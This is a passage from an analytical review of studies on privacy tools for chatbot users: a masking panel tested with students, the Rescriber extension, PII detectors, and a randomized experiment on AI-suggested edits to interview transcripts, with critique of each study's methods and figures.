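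Other people trust the opt-out less than P4 did. P1 used it but doubted it would stop every use of her information without her consent. In the survey by Kwesi and colleagues, the training opt-out made people feel less protected than any of the other eight controls did. Learning about it made some participants worry for the first time about their conversations being used for training. People with this reaction might mask more after seeing the control, so placing it next to the masking tools could have opposite effects on different users.

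P3 first said she would opt out of training, but she left it on after reading the option's description, which the team had copied from ChatGPT. Nezhad and colleagues point out that the description stresses the benefits of sharing and does not immediately mention privacy risks. The setting's name does the same. In April 2024, OpenAI changed it from "Chat History & Training" to "Improve the model for everyone", as BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* reported. In the Reddit posts that Ali and colleagues studied, one user complained that guides to opting out still used the old name.

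The wording is a plausible reason for P3's decision, since she changed her mind right after reading it. But she didn't say why, and the description may have convinced her that training was useful or harmless. She also masked every detail the panel flagged, which left less for OpenAI to train on. To measure the effect of the wording, researchers would have to show different descriptions to different people.

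Switching off memory was less popular than the opt-out because students thought they would lose something. Seven mentioned memory's benefits, such as not having to repeat instructions and getting better answers. But the simulation exaggerated the loss. Its chatbot could use the last seven messages with memory on but only the latest one with memory off, even within the same conversation. ChatGPT's real memory setting controls what carries over from other chats. P2 and P4, who switched memory off, were unclear about what this would do, and P4 had not expected the chatbot to forget earlier messages in the same conversation. We therefore can't infer much from the study about how many people would switch off memory in ChatGPT if a panel offered it.

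### What students remembered a week later

Students retook the opening survey at least a week after the second session. Their answers to one question, about how to protect sensitive information when using ChatGPT, had changed a great deal.

| Protective step | Students who named it before | Students who named it after |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out sensitive material | 10 | 4 |
| Masking individual details | 3 | 10 |
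| Using placeholders | 2 | 9 |
| Faking | 1 | 7 |
| Generalizing | 0 | 2 |
| Opting out of training | 2 | 1 |
| Switching off memory | 0 | 2 |

All ten students could now describe masking, including P8 and P10, who had masked nothing. They may have learned about it from seeing the panel or from the survey right after the second session, which asked for their thoughts on each part of the panel, including the masking tools. Everyone therefore had to recall the tools in writing before the final survey.

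Fewer students mentioned leaving information out. They presumably still knew they could do this, but masking was the newer idea. The change could matter if it affects what people do. Someone who wants to know what a lease says about holding parties protects more information by copying only that clause than by masking details in the whole document, because copying the clause leaves out the rest of the lease, including any details the tool would miss.

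The built-in controls were less memorable. Eight students had explored them, but only one named opting out in the final survey. Before the sessions, three students had also mentioned temporary chats and two had mentioned deleting their history. The researchers didn't count mentions of either afterwards because the simulation didn't include those features.

Students' ideas about what makes information sensitive changed little. Seven defined it before the sessions as information that only certain people should have access to, and seven did afterwards. The number who mentioned harm from a leak fell from seven to five, and the number who mentioned identifying a person fell from five to three. Their reasons for protecting information also changed little overall, though different students gave them. Three students expressed distrust of chatbot companies before the sessions, and four different students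 did afterwards. Answers to open questions can vary this much from one occasion to the next, so differences of one or two students mean very little. The rise from three to ten students for masking is much too large to dismiss in this way.

The FAQs were supposed to teach students about these broader questions, but only two students opened them and only one read any answers. P2 said she hadn't felt the need to read them because the panel was self-explanatory. She seems to have expected instructions for using the panel, which is what the label "FAQ" often means. The questions were also near the bottom of the panel and opened in a separate window, while the students had tasks to finish.

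The FAQs could have helped at least one student. In the opening survey, P9 wrote that sensitive details stay in ChatGPT's database forever and that any other user could extract them by asking the right questions. As one of the FAQs explained, models can reproduce fragments of their training text, but they don't look up users' messages in a shared database. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues suggest moving such explanations into the list of flagged details, with a short reason why each one may be sensitive. The study did not test this, but it would put the explanations in the part of the panel that most students used.

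### Interruptions and confusing labels

Seven students liked that the panel opened automatically. P7 said that if she'd had to look for it, she would have sent her messages without thinking about private information. Her account fits the first session, when nobody looked for the built-in controls.

P5 and P9 nevertheless found the repeated interruptions tedious, particularly when the panel flagged details they didn't consider sensitive. P5 gave the example of names, which were the most common type of detail in both versions of the tasks, so anyone who shared his view would have seen many unnecessary warnings. Both students had used the panel for only one session, and in daily use people may learn to dismiss a warning that appears too often.

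Both suggested that the panel remember how a user prefers to mask each type of detail, and P9 also wanted one button to mask everything. Saved preferences would suit details that people treat consistently, and everyone who masked had at least one type they always masked the same way. A universal button would be less suitable. P9 himself later masked some details and kept others depending on the task, so he would often have had to undo some of the button's masking.

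Four students had trouble telling the masking options apart by name. The panel called masking "anonymizing", placeholders "retracting", and the other options "generalizing" and "faking". Three of the four worked out what the options did by using the button that jumps to a detail in the message and watching the text change. The fourth, P6, never used this button and suggested adding something like it, unaware it already existed. P1, P2 and P3, who had not reported trouble with the labels, never used it either.

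In a more serious misunderstanding, three of the ten computer science students (P2, P6 and P9) at first thought the panel had automatically masked the flagged details. P2 thought the "Anonymize all" button meant that the work was finished, until she clicked on it. Someone with this belief could send the message and disclose every flagged detail while feeling protected, though the papers do not report whether this happened. People with less technical experience might make the mistake more often. P2 suggested changing the label to "Select an option", which would make it clear that the user still has to act.

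### Did the panel cause the change?

Nezhad and colleagues conclude that students were less likely to disclose sensitive information when they used the chatbot with the panel. The sessions differed enough to support this as a description, since nobody masked anything in the first session and eight students did in the second. But every student used the panel in the second session, so it is harder to say how much of the change was due to the panel.

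The team alternated the task versions, so the difference between the emails in version A and the complaints in version B cannot explain the overall change. It did not alternate which session had the panel, so anything else that changed between the first session and the second could also have contributed. Neither paper lists this as a limitation.

Practice is one possible explanation for the change between sessions. By the second session, students knew the interface and the kind of tasks to expect, so they may have had more attention to give to privacy. But if practice had a strong effect, some students should have become more careful over the three tasks of the first session, and the papers describe no such trend. P1, the only student who protected anything in that session, became less careful as it went on.

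Suspicion about the purpose of the study is a stronger candidate. The researchers didn't reveal that they were studying privacy, but their opening survey was mostly about it. A student who remembered the survey and then saw a privacy panel could easily have guessed the study's purpose and used the panel to be helpful. P5's comments suggest he saw masking as part of the assignment. He later wrote that he had realized how much he might be leaking when he "was tasked with censoring that data", although the instructions never asked him to censor anything.

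The survey alone cannot have made students protective, since eight of them showed no concern for privacy in the first session. The panel could still have triggered the suspicion by confirming what the survey had suggested. In that case the panel did cause the masking, but partly for a reason that would not apply at home, where no researcher is recording the screen.

Other evidence suggests that the panel worked as intended. Students gave task-related reasons for their choices, such as whether a date of birth mattered to a car lease, and they sometimes decided against masking. People who only wanted to please the researchers would probably have masked everything. P5 and P1 both said they masked because it was easy, and the panel was designed to make it easy. The panel probably caused some of the change, but a study of ten students tested in a fixed order can't show how much.

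If half the students had used the panel first, the researchers could have compared students with and without it in the first session, when nobody had any practice. The second session would have shown whether students who had used the panel kept removing details by hand once it was gone. Students might still have suspected what the study was about, because the panel reveals the subject whenever it appears. To avoid that, researchers would need to observe people in their own chats until they stop thinking about being in a study.

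Nezhad and colleagues did not observe any chatbot use after the second session, so we don't know whether the students changed their habits. Seven said taking part had made them think more about privacy or be more careful about what they send. P2 said she had started checking her prompts and removing or faking private details where she could. Two of the seven, P8 and P10, had masked nothing when the panel offered to do it for them.

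## Rescriber: a browser extension that finds and masks personal details before sending

The panel in the student study only had to work on the researchers' own documents, but an everyday tool has to search for personal details in text its designers have never seen. In *Rescriber* (2024), Zhou, Wu and colleagues describe a Chrome extension for ChatGPT that uses a language model to do this.

Rescriber also covers more types of personal detail than the panel did. Its 13 categories include health, finances, education, employers and personal attributes such as age and religion, as well as names and numbers. The wider list is useful because people can be identified without a name. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) gives the example of a 67-year-old who mentions having had a stent procedure at a particular hospital three months earlier.

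### One message from draft to reply

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the extension with an invented user, Nova, who is studying in South Korea. Nova and her friend Jennie have been invited to a party where people will probably drink, but Jennie is allergic to alcohol. Nova asks ChatGPT for advice, mentioning that they are both 20 and above the legal drinking age.

1. When Nova stops typing, Rescriber sends her draft to the detector with the list of categories. The detector returns each sensitive detail and its type.
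2. Rescriber highlights the details, including Jennie's name, their ages and the allergy. Nova can also see them in a list.
3. Nova replaces "Jennie" with the placeholder [NAME1] and asks for a vaguer version of "20 years old", which the model changes to "young adults". She keeps the allergy and the country because the advice depends on them.
4. The changes appear in the text box, and Nova sends the message. ChatGPT receives the masked version and uses [NAME1] in its reply.
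5. Rescriber looks up [NAME1] in a list stored on Nova's computer and displays "Jennie" in the reply. OpenAI still has only the placeholder.

The last step saves users from putting names back by hand, which one student in the panel study disliked having to do after faking details. It works only for placeholders, because each one stands for a known original. If ChatGPT writes about "young adults", Rescriber does not change the phrase back to "20 years old". Restoring the meaning of a masked prompt can require a separately trained model, according to *P2Skill* (2026).

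Restoring also fails when ChatGPT invents placeholders. One of the study's prompts asked for a reply to an email that Dr. Emily Clarke had sent to a man called Martin. In one test, Rescriber restored both names, but ChatGPT had added [POSITION], [AFFILIATION2] and [CONTACT INFORMATION] under Martin's name. Rescriber had no originals for these, so they stayed in the reply. ChatGPT also invented details when the email was not masked, giving Martin a surname and phone number in another test.

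Generalizing was less predictable. The detector changed "KCMO" (Kansas City, Missouri) to "major city in the Midwest" on one attempt and "my city" on another, which would be useless to someone asking about local services. It also changed "have a baby" to "unplanned pregnancy", which the participant considered more sensitive than the original.

Unlike the panel, Rescriber never holds a message back, so someone who presses Enter before checking the highlights sends the original text. One participant asked for a safeguard against this, while another disliked having to interrupt his habit of typing a message and sending it immediately.

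### Local and remote detection

Zhou and colleagues built two versions of Rescriber. One uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the whole draft goes to OpenAI's servers before the user can mask anything. They included this version to show what a leading model could do. The other version uses Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to run on an Apple laptop with 16 GB of memory, so the unmasked draft can stay on the user's computer.

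They tested both on 240 texts from a public collection, after two of the researchers checked which details were sensitive. They also tested Presidio, an older Microsoft detector that relies on pattern matching and simpler language processing.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Average time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 94% | 1.4 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B on an Apple M2 computer | 63% | 94% | 3.4 seconds |
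| Presidio on the same computer | 68% | 69% | 0.7 seconds |

The researchers write that both versions outperformed Presidio, but Llama, the small model, found slightly fewer of the sensitive details than Presidio did. Its advantage was far fewer false alarms. If the tenant from the first section masked everything flagged in the lease, and the detectors did as well on it as on these texts, about 10 of the 87 details would remain with GPT-4o and about 32 with Llama.

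Eight people installed the local version on their own Apple computers and tried it on an email task. They were comfortable with its speed, giving it a median rating of 6.5 out of 7. For the main interviews, however, the researchers ran the small model on a Google cloud server so that participants would not need powerful computers. One participant praised Rescriber's privacy because he assumed that it ran locally and stored nothing, but neither version he tried ran locally, and he could not tell this from the screen.

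The same man observed that using Rescriber meant trusting an extension instead of ChatGPT. That trust can be misplaced. Koi, a security company, examined Urban VPN Proxy, a Chrome extension with over six million users that offered to warn people about personal data in their prompts. Koi found that since July 2025 the extension had also been copying entire conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots to Urban VPN's servers, even when users turned the warnings off. Koi sells protection against such extensions, but Urban VPN itself states in its privacy policy that it collects prompts and replies and discloses prompts for "marketing analytics purposes".

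### Twelve people, two detectors

Zhou and colleagues recruited through Prolific without mentioning privacy in the invitation. Participants had to have privacy concerns about ChatGPT, and 105 of the 275 people who completed a screening survey had such concerns and were willing to be interviewed. The researchers invited 28 of the 105 at random, and 12 completed the study. Eleven of the 12 said they had already tried to limit what they told ChatGPT.

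Each participant watched a three-minute demonstration video and then used Rescriber in four sessions during a recorded video call. They tried one supplied prompt and one of their own with both detectors, without knowing which detector they were using. The supplied prompt was the email to Martin, a table of 11 invented travelers to analyze, or a request for a thank-you letter to a therapist. The researchers asked participants to take their own prompt from a past ChatGPT conversation. Participants could try each prompt more than once.

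| Prompt | Attempts with a satisfactory reply | Details replaced by placeholders | Details generalized | Total masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 8 of 9 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Travel table | 7 of 8 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 30.0 |
| Letter to therapist | 9 of 9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Participant's own | 25 of 32 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The last three columns are averages per attempt, counting only attempts that ended in a satisfactory reply. Overall, 84% of attempts did. The rate was 92% for the supplied prompts but 78% for people's own, perhaps because people knew better what they wanted from an answer to their own prompts.

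The figure of 30.0 for the travel table reflects the material more than the participants' caution. The table gives each traveler's name, age, gender, nationality, destination and dates, and Rescriber lets users select every flagged detail at once. Masking also made the analysis worse. In one reply, ChatGPT could not describe the gender balance because placeholders had replaced some travelers' genders.

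The 1.3 for people's own prompts is the most important of these figures. People had written these messages for their own purposes and had been willing to send them, so the figure counts what Rescriber led them to remove. The travelers, by contrast, were fictional, and participants had no stake in the travelers' privacy or the quality of the analysis.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the figure is low because people were uncomfortable showing personal conversations in a recorded session. Many described using ChatGPT for family legal questions, medical arrangements or retirement savings but chose a less revealing prompt for the study. If so, people might remove more with Rescriber in private use. But they may also have kept details because their questions depended on them, or left sensitive ones out when they first wrote the message. The researchers don't report how many sensitive details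 each prompt contained, so 1.3 could be most of them or only a few, and the amount people still disclosed is unknown.

No participant handled the same prompts without Rescriber during the study. People who already limited what they shared might have removed Emily Clarke's email address without it, so we can't credit the extension with every masked detail. Participants had also just watched a video on how to mask details, and a researcher was watching them, so some might ignore the highlights at home.

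Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have praised the tool because they were being observed. To limit this, they called the versions "Model 1" and "Model 2", did not say which one they mainly wanted to evaluate, and encouraged criticism. These precautions make the comparison between the detectors fairer, but they do much less to prevent inflated ratings for Rescriber as a whole, because the interview script introduced it as something "our team has created".

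In the study, participants understood the extension, masked details selectively and often got satisfactory answers afterwards. One woman expected a much worse reply after removing health information from her prompt, but found little difference. Twelve participants are enough to reveal such reactions and problems with the extension's design, but too few to estimate how common they are.

### Similar ratings despite different protection

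Participants removed an average of 8.0 details per satisfactory attempt with GPT-4o and 4.1 with Llama. GPT-4o also found more details in the benchmark texts, but only about 1.4 times as many, so the gap is larger than recall alone would predict. One possible reason is that the GPT-4o version also grouped different forms of the same name, so users could mask them together.

The travel table may explain more, because it accounts for about 70% of all the details removed in satisfactory attempts and only four participants used it. Zhou and colleagues don't give results by detector for each prompt, so the twofold difference could come largely from this table.

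After each session, participants rated four statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Median with GPT-4o | Median with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Rescriber reduces disclosure of unnecessary information | 5 | 5 |
| Rescriber reduces disclosure of personal information | 5 | 4.5 |
| I have fewer privacy concerns with Rescriber | 5 | 4 |
| I would use Rescriber if it were well designed | 5 | 5 |

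None of the differences was statistically significant, but a test with 12 participants can easily miss a moderate difference, especially when both versions score close to the maximum. The ratings show that a detector with 63% recall can make people feel well protected.

A likely reason is that people judged Rescriber by what it flagged, since they had no list of what it had missed. One participant called it "a massive step up" from ChatGPT alone, which flags nothing. Several had not realized that some of the highlighted details might be sensitive. Someone who overlooks a detail in their own message is unlikely to notice that Rescriber missed it too.

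Participants noticed some omissions when the second detector flagged something the first had missed. They used the same prompt twice, which made the comparison easy, but an ordinary user would see only one set of results. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing results from several models so that users can see what any one of them missed.

Participants who noticed a missed detail could react strongly. One man said the tool lost "all of its reputability with me right away". If participants had noticed most of the details Llama missed, they would probably have rated it lower.

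But the ratings may also reflect detections that the recall scores left out. One participant preferred Llama because it flagged height and weight, which GPT-4o had ignored. Neither detail was among the 13 categories, so flagging them did not count in the benchmark. A user could therefore reasonably prefer the detector with lower recall if it found the details that mattered to them.

A larger experiment also suggests that people overlook disclosures, even of information they consider sensitive. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people use an AI agent that wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat. Participants first marked the personal information they did not want the others to know. Of those whose agent had access to all of this information, 37% did not recognize that the agent had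 revealed some of it. Participants were checking messages the agent had written, so the rate may differ when people check their own prompts.

Relying on a detector could make this worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, leads people in fields such as aviation to overlook problems the system fails to flag. Rescriber's participants sometimes avoided this. One masked "polyvagal therapist" (a therapist who uses a particular approach to trauma) after one detector had flagged it and the other had not. In the panel study, by contrast, only one of the ten students removed types of detail that the panel never flagged.

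### Detectors since 2024

Local detection has become easier and more accurate since GPT-4o and Llama 3 were released in 2024. Chrome now includes Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the user's device, as *As We May Search* (2026) notes. In 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free detector that can run on a laptop, and reported 98% recall on a public benchmark.

Independent tests were less favorable. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found that the filter caught 85% of personal details in general examples, 82% in medical text and 49% in English financial text (its recall). On a score that combines recall with precision, Privacy Filter beat GPT-4o on general examples, 0.86 to 0.54, but lost on medical text, 0.46 to 0.70. Only about a third of its flags on medical text were correct, so a user asking about symptoms could see many unnecessary warnings.

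Privacy Filter also has only eight categories, covering names, contact details, dates, web addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It could flag "Jennie" in Nova's message, but it has no category for the allergy.

Recall figures from different tests are also hard to compare, because researchers disagree about what counts as a sensitive detail. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, tested a small detector for 12 kinds of identifier, such as passport and card numbers. For the same output, its recall for Social Security numbers was 92% by their own labels but 24% by the dataset's original ones. Many of the original labels assigned a number to a particular type of document without any supporting context. One marked the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number. We therefore can't measure progress by subtracting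 Llama's 63% from Privacy Filter's 98%.

Newer chatbots may also need fewer personal details. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the most heavily masked version of each real user message that still produced an acceptable answer after the original details were restored. With GPT-5, placeholders could replace 86% of the sensitive details, compared with 19% for a very small model. But finding these versions required repeated trials. When models had to choose the masking in advance, they often generalized details that placeholders could have replaced, so the prompts revealed more than necessary.

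## A randomized experiment with 188 people: AI suggestions against free editing

A randomized experiment can show how many details people would remove without a privacy tool, which the Rescriber study could not. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), Li, Xiao and Li gave 188 people the same chatbot interview, randomly assigned them to one of three ways of finishing it, and compared how much PII remained in the transcripts.

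Unlike in ordinary chatbot use, participants could edit only after the interview had ended, when the chatbot already had all their answers. The experiment therefore tests whether people will clean up what they have already disclosed, not whether they will disclose less to a chatbot.

### A chatbot that asks for names and dates

The researchers used Prolific to recruit US adults who had used AI to prepare for a job interview or during one. The invitation described a chat about using AI for job interviews. Participants were paid $4, and half finished within 19 minutes. Unlike Rescriber's participants, they did not need to have privacy concerns, so they are probably closer to typical users.

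The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini. It covered six topics in order: education, the participant's current job, how they had used AI around interviews, moments when this made them nervous, whether such use was appropriate, and any use they would rather hide from others. Participants could skip questions but could not paste text, a restriction meant to discourage answers written by AI.

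The chatbot asked for PII directly in many of its follow-up questions, such as when participants had started and finished their degree, where their university was and who employed them. It also asked who had taught them the most, adding that "naming a person can sometimes help you reflect more concretely".

Li, Xiao and Li write that their results confirm that people overshare with interview chatbots, though someone who names a professor when asked to is answering the question. To find out how much a chatbot's questions affect what people disclose, researchers have to vary how it asks, as Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) did in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that used different strategies to draw out personal information, with an ordinary chatbot for comparison.

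### Three ways to finish

After the interview, 66 participants went straight to a survey without seeing their transcript again. Another 62 could freely edit the whole transcript, including the chatbot's messages.

The remaining 60 could edit freely and also had AI suggestions. The researchers' system, called EDIT, sent the transcript to a language model that searched for PII in categories taken from Rescriber, such as names, places, dates, employers and health information. EDIT put a wavy red line under each detail it found. Clicking on a detail opened a card that explained the risk and offered to mask it with a placeholder or a vaguer phrase. For example, "State of Ohio" could become [Geolocation1], and a tech company "in Boston" could become one "in a major city". Participants could also ignore a suggestion or restore the original.

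The main outcome was residual disclosure, measured as the number of PII details per message in the final transcript. The researchers also compared each transcript before and after editing, scored the quality of the answers, and asked participants to rate their comfort, control and confidence. They needed separate consent to collect the unedited transcripts. All participants gave it, though they could have refused and still received full payment.

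### What remained in the transcripts

| | No editing | Free editing | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| PII details per message at the end | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Change through editing | None | 2.6% more | 41.2% less |

With AI suggestions, about one PII detail remained for every nine messages, compared with one for every four in the other two groups. Chance alone would almost never produce a difference this large (p < 0.001).

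Forty-one of the 60 people in the AI group (68%) used the suggestions at least once. The other 19 used none, although masking took only a click or two and they were not waiting for an answer that it could make worse. If the two sets of people started with similar amounts of PII, the 41 removed about 60% of theirs. Even the AI group as a whole left in more than half of its PII.

In the AI group, participants who started with the most PII also left the most in. The quarter with the least PII began with an average of 3.5 details and removed 62% of them, while the quarter with the most began with 13.3 and removed 36%. That would leave those with the most PII about 8.5 details each, more than twice as many as those with the least had before editing.

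The number of clicks may have put off people who disclosed a lot, since EDIT asked them to decide on each detail. They may also care less about privacy. The pattern is uncertain, because the correlation between the initial amount of PII and the share removed was only −0.21, which could easily arise by chance among 60 people. If the pattern is real, this kind of tool removes a smaller share of PII for people who disclose more.

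The edits clustered at the start of the interview. Participants with AI suggestions edited 48% of their messages about education, 15% of those about their job and 13% of those about using AI. They edited at most 2.3% of their messages on each of the last three topics. Li, Xiao and Li see this as a strength, because the early answers contained most of the names, places and dates.

The later answers, however, could contain the more damaging admissions, such as hiding AI use from an employer. A detector that looks for identifying details isn't designed to flag an admission that names nobody. Masking the employer's name in an earlier answer makes the admission harder to trace to a person, but the remaining clues may still be enough. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) masked named entities in invented interviews based on real people with public web pages. At least one AI model could still identify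 the person in 85.3% of a sample of interviews that models had been able to trace before the masking.

### What people did when they edited freely

The researchers sorted the edits by type, and their counts explain much of the difference between the groups.

| Type of edit | AI suggestions | Free editing |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder with a type label | 111 | 0 |
| Generalizing | 35 | 2 |
| Removing content | 2 | 1 |
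| Asterisks or similar characters | 0 | 4 |
| Adding content | 0 | 7 |
| Correcting typing or format | 0 | 7 |
| Changing an answer | 0 | 3 |

The 62 people with free editing made only 24 of these edits, and only seven clearly hid something. Most treated the transcript as a draft to correct or complete. One person had misunderstood a question during the interview and went back to correct the answer.

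Free editing seems to have left the amount of PII about the same. Li, Xiao and Li conclude that unguided editing can backfire, because PII rose by 2.6% in this group, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from so few edits. According to the paper, about 19% of the group's edits reduced PII, 12% increased it and 69% made no difference, percentages that fit five, three and 18 edits.

The instructions may partly explain this. The researchers told this group to make any changes they wished, and people given that instruction with an editable transcript may well start proofreading. The red lines and risk cards shown to the AI group made it obvious that the task was about privacy. The experiment shows that AI suggestions work better than an open invitation to edit. It is unknown how they compare with a plain request to remove anything identifying, which would take almost no effort to add.

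Researchers could also make that request before the interview. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), researchers asked participants not to name companies, clients, projects or people. They also instructed the AI interviewer to avoid collecting such details and to ask for a more general answer where necessary. Afterwards, they checked the transcripts and removed or generalized the details that remained. This approach can keep details from reaching the chatbot, but the study had no comparison group to show how often it did.

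### How the researchers counted PII

The paper describes only one method of finding PII, the language-model detector behind the suggestions. It doesn't mention another method for counting the PII that remained, or any human check of the counts. The researchers therefore probably used the same detector to suggest what participants should mask and to measure how well they had done.

This would make the 41.2% look better than it is, because details that the detector missed would be absent from the counts both before and after editing. The figure would be the share of flagged details that people masked, not of all their sensitive details. In the tests of Rescriber, GPT-4o found 88% of sensitive details. If EDIT's detector did equally well and participants masked only what it flagged, they removed about 36% of the total (0.88 × 0.412). If it found only 63%, as Rescriber's small local model did,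 the figure would be 26%.

The same arrangement could understate the protection from free editing. The detector had no category for job titles, for example, although "assistant principal" together with a school district may identify a single person. Someone who noticed this and deleted the title would have protected themselves without lowering their count.

Language models can also give different counts for the same text on different occasions, which might explain a mismatch in the results. The paper reports that 22.6% of the free-editing group reduced their PII, which would be 14 people, but the group made only seven edits that clearly hid something. Either the percentage refers to a smaller group, or the PII count fell in some transcripts that nobody had edited for privacy. Zhan and colleagues also used software to extract personal information from conversations, but they checked its output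 by hand for 60 conversations and found good agreement.

The main finding, however, doesn't depend on the detector's accuracy. Two of the researchers read some of the edits to develop categories, and one then classified the rest. By that classification, people with AI suggestions replaced details with placeholders or vaguer phrases 146 times, while people who edited freely did so twice.

### Where the groups started

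The final counts fairly measure the tool's effect only if the three groups disclosed similar amounts during the interview. The paper doesn't report each group's average count before editing, but we can estimate it from the final counts and the percentage changes.

If the AI group ended at 0.107 details per message after removing 41.2%, it began at about 0.107 ÷ (1 − 0.412) = 0.18. The free-editing group began at about 0.259 ÷ 1.026 = 0.25, and the group without editing had 0.247 throughout. By this estimate, the AI group had disclosed about a quarter less than the others before it saw any suggestions, which would account for nearly half of its final gap with the group without editing. Comparing the final transcripts of those two groups puts the PII reduction from AI suggestions at 57%, while comparing the AI group's final transcripts with its originals gives 41%.

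This calculation is rough because it assumes that 41.2% is the reduction in the group's total PII, as the paper's text states. A figure in the paper instead presents the same results as averages of individual percentages, which can't be used to calculate a starting count. The paper gives counts before editing for the highest and lowest quarters of the AI group, but these are totals per person, and it doesn't state how many messages each total covers.

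If the estimate is right, the starting gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the random assignment. Given how much participants varied, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. A more likely explanation is what the researchers told people. Both editing groups knew from the consent form and a notice in the chat window that they would be able to edit their answers. In the AI group's notice, the researchers also told people that an AI would analyze the transcript for privacy, which may have reminded them to be careful while they were still talking.

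In that case, the lower starting point would be part of the tool's effect, and 57% would be the better figure. That would also be more interesting for chatbot users, because it would mean a notice had reduced what people told the chatbot in the first place. But the study was not designed to test this, and the evidence for it is a number back-calculated from two others.

The control paradox suggests that people talk more freely when they expect to be able to edit later, but the free-editing group seems to have started at almost the same level of disclosure as people who could not edit at all. Li, Xiao and Li could settle this by publishing the counts from the original transcripts, which every participant in the two editing groups agreed to share.

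### Awareness or less effort

Li, Xiao and Li give two reasons why the suggestions worked. The first is awareness: a name, a city and a graduation year may each seem harmless when the chatbot asks for them, but seeing all three underlined on one page may show how much they reveal together. The second is convenience, since participants could mask a detail with a click, without having to think of a replacement. The researchers add that most people leave a document as they find it, so making changes almost effortless helps.

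Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment cannot separate them because the same 60 people received both the underlining and the buttons. Separating them would require two more groups. One would see the underlining and the explanations but type any changes themselves. The other would have a button that masks whatever text they select, without any hint of what to select. Awareness would be the main reason if the first group removed nearly as much PII as people with the full tool, and reduced effort would be the main reason if the second group did.

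If people mainly lack awareness, a simple warning would solve most of the problem, and a chatbot company could add one cheaply. But if effort is the obstacle, warnings alone would achieve little and might only annoy people.

Few studies isolate awareness. *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures* (2024) came close. It showed 21 Reddit users the personal disclosures that a language model had found in two of their own posts, then asked how seeing them affected their awareness of the risks. But the study used 75-minute interviews without a comparison group, and the participants had already published the posts.

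In the EDIT experiment, a few people accepted a vaguer phrase and then made it more specific. One changed "a major city" to "Northern California", and another "a college" to "a college online". This suggests they were thinking about how much to reveal, not just clicking through.

However, every participant who masked details then agreed to give the researchers the unmasked transcripts too. If the suggestions had alarmed people about what they had revealed, at least a few would probably have refused, since they could refuse without penalty. Perhaps they trusted the researchers and worried more about who else might read the edited version. Or many may not have minded much either way, and masked details because the tool gave them a button for it.

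Participants may also have understood the suggestions as corrections that the research team wanted them to make, a third possibility that the researchers don't discuss. EDIT used a wavy red underline, like the one word processors use for spelling mistakes, and its masking buttons began with the word "Accept". To measure this effect, researchers could underline some harmless words too and count how often people mask them. A high rate would mean that people were following the tool's suggestions without judging the details for themselves.

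### Equal confidence with unequal protection

Participants in the two editing groups rated similar statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Free editing | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Editing improved my sense of privacy control | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| I understood how it could protect, or helped protect, my privacy | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Editing made me more confident about what I shared | 4.00 | 3.97 |

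None of the differences is statistically significant. With about 60 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of half a point, so a large gap in perception is unlikely. All three groups, including the one that could not edit, also gave similar answers about how comfortable they had felt sharing personal information and whether they would discuss sensitive topics with the chatbot in future.

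People whose transcripts still contained all their PII felt as confident about what they had shared as people who had removed two-fifths of it. A company that tested the two designs only with a satisfaction survey would find no difference between them, and free editing is cheaper to build. Rescriber's ratings were an equally poor guide to protection.

Li, Xiao and Li say that free editing may create a false sense of safety, which goes somewhat further than the ratings support. People who can change every word of a transcript have control over it, whether or not they use it, so a high rating for control is accurate. Someone who doesn't mind a university knowing their employer's name can also be confident about sharing it. To show that the confidence was false, the researchers would have to ask participants how many identifying details remained in their transcript, or whether a stranger could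 identify them, and check their answers.

The second statement's wording also differed between the groups. People with free editing rated whether they understood how to use the feature to protect their privacy, while the others rated whether they understood how the AI suggestions had helped them. A person can understand how to delete a name and still not notice that the name is there.

### The effect on the answers

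Masking could make an interview less useful to the people who conduct it. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5 score each answer from 0 to 2 for relevance, clarity and specificity, then multiplied the three scores to get an overall score from 0 to 8. The model's scores agreed reasonably well with human scores on a set of answers that both had rated.

The averages were 4.92 without editing, 4.95 with AI suggestions and 5.24 with free editing. The median answer length was 14 words in every group. Li, Xiao and Li report no significant differences and conclude that people can protect their privacy without making the data worse.

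The comparison between AI suggestions and no editing supports them, since 4.95 and 4.92 are practically the same. The score for free editing is harder to explain. This group scored higher than the group without editing, and the paper's margins of error imply that chance would not easily explain the difference. But its members made only about two dozen edits in about 1,500 answers. Even if every edit had turned a worthless answer into a perfect one, the average would have risen by less than 0.2. This group probably gave slightly better answers during the interview, which is another sign that the three groups were not quite alike before editing began.

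The average also doesn't show how individual answers changed. The scoring instructions give a company name or a location as an example of a highly specific answer, so an answer of only "New Jersey" should lose points when it becomes [Geolocation1]. Most answers contained no PII to mask, so such losses would barely change the average. The researchers scored both the original and final answers, so they could have compared each edited answer with its original, but they report only the group averages.

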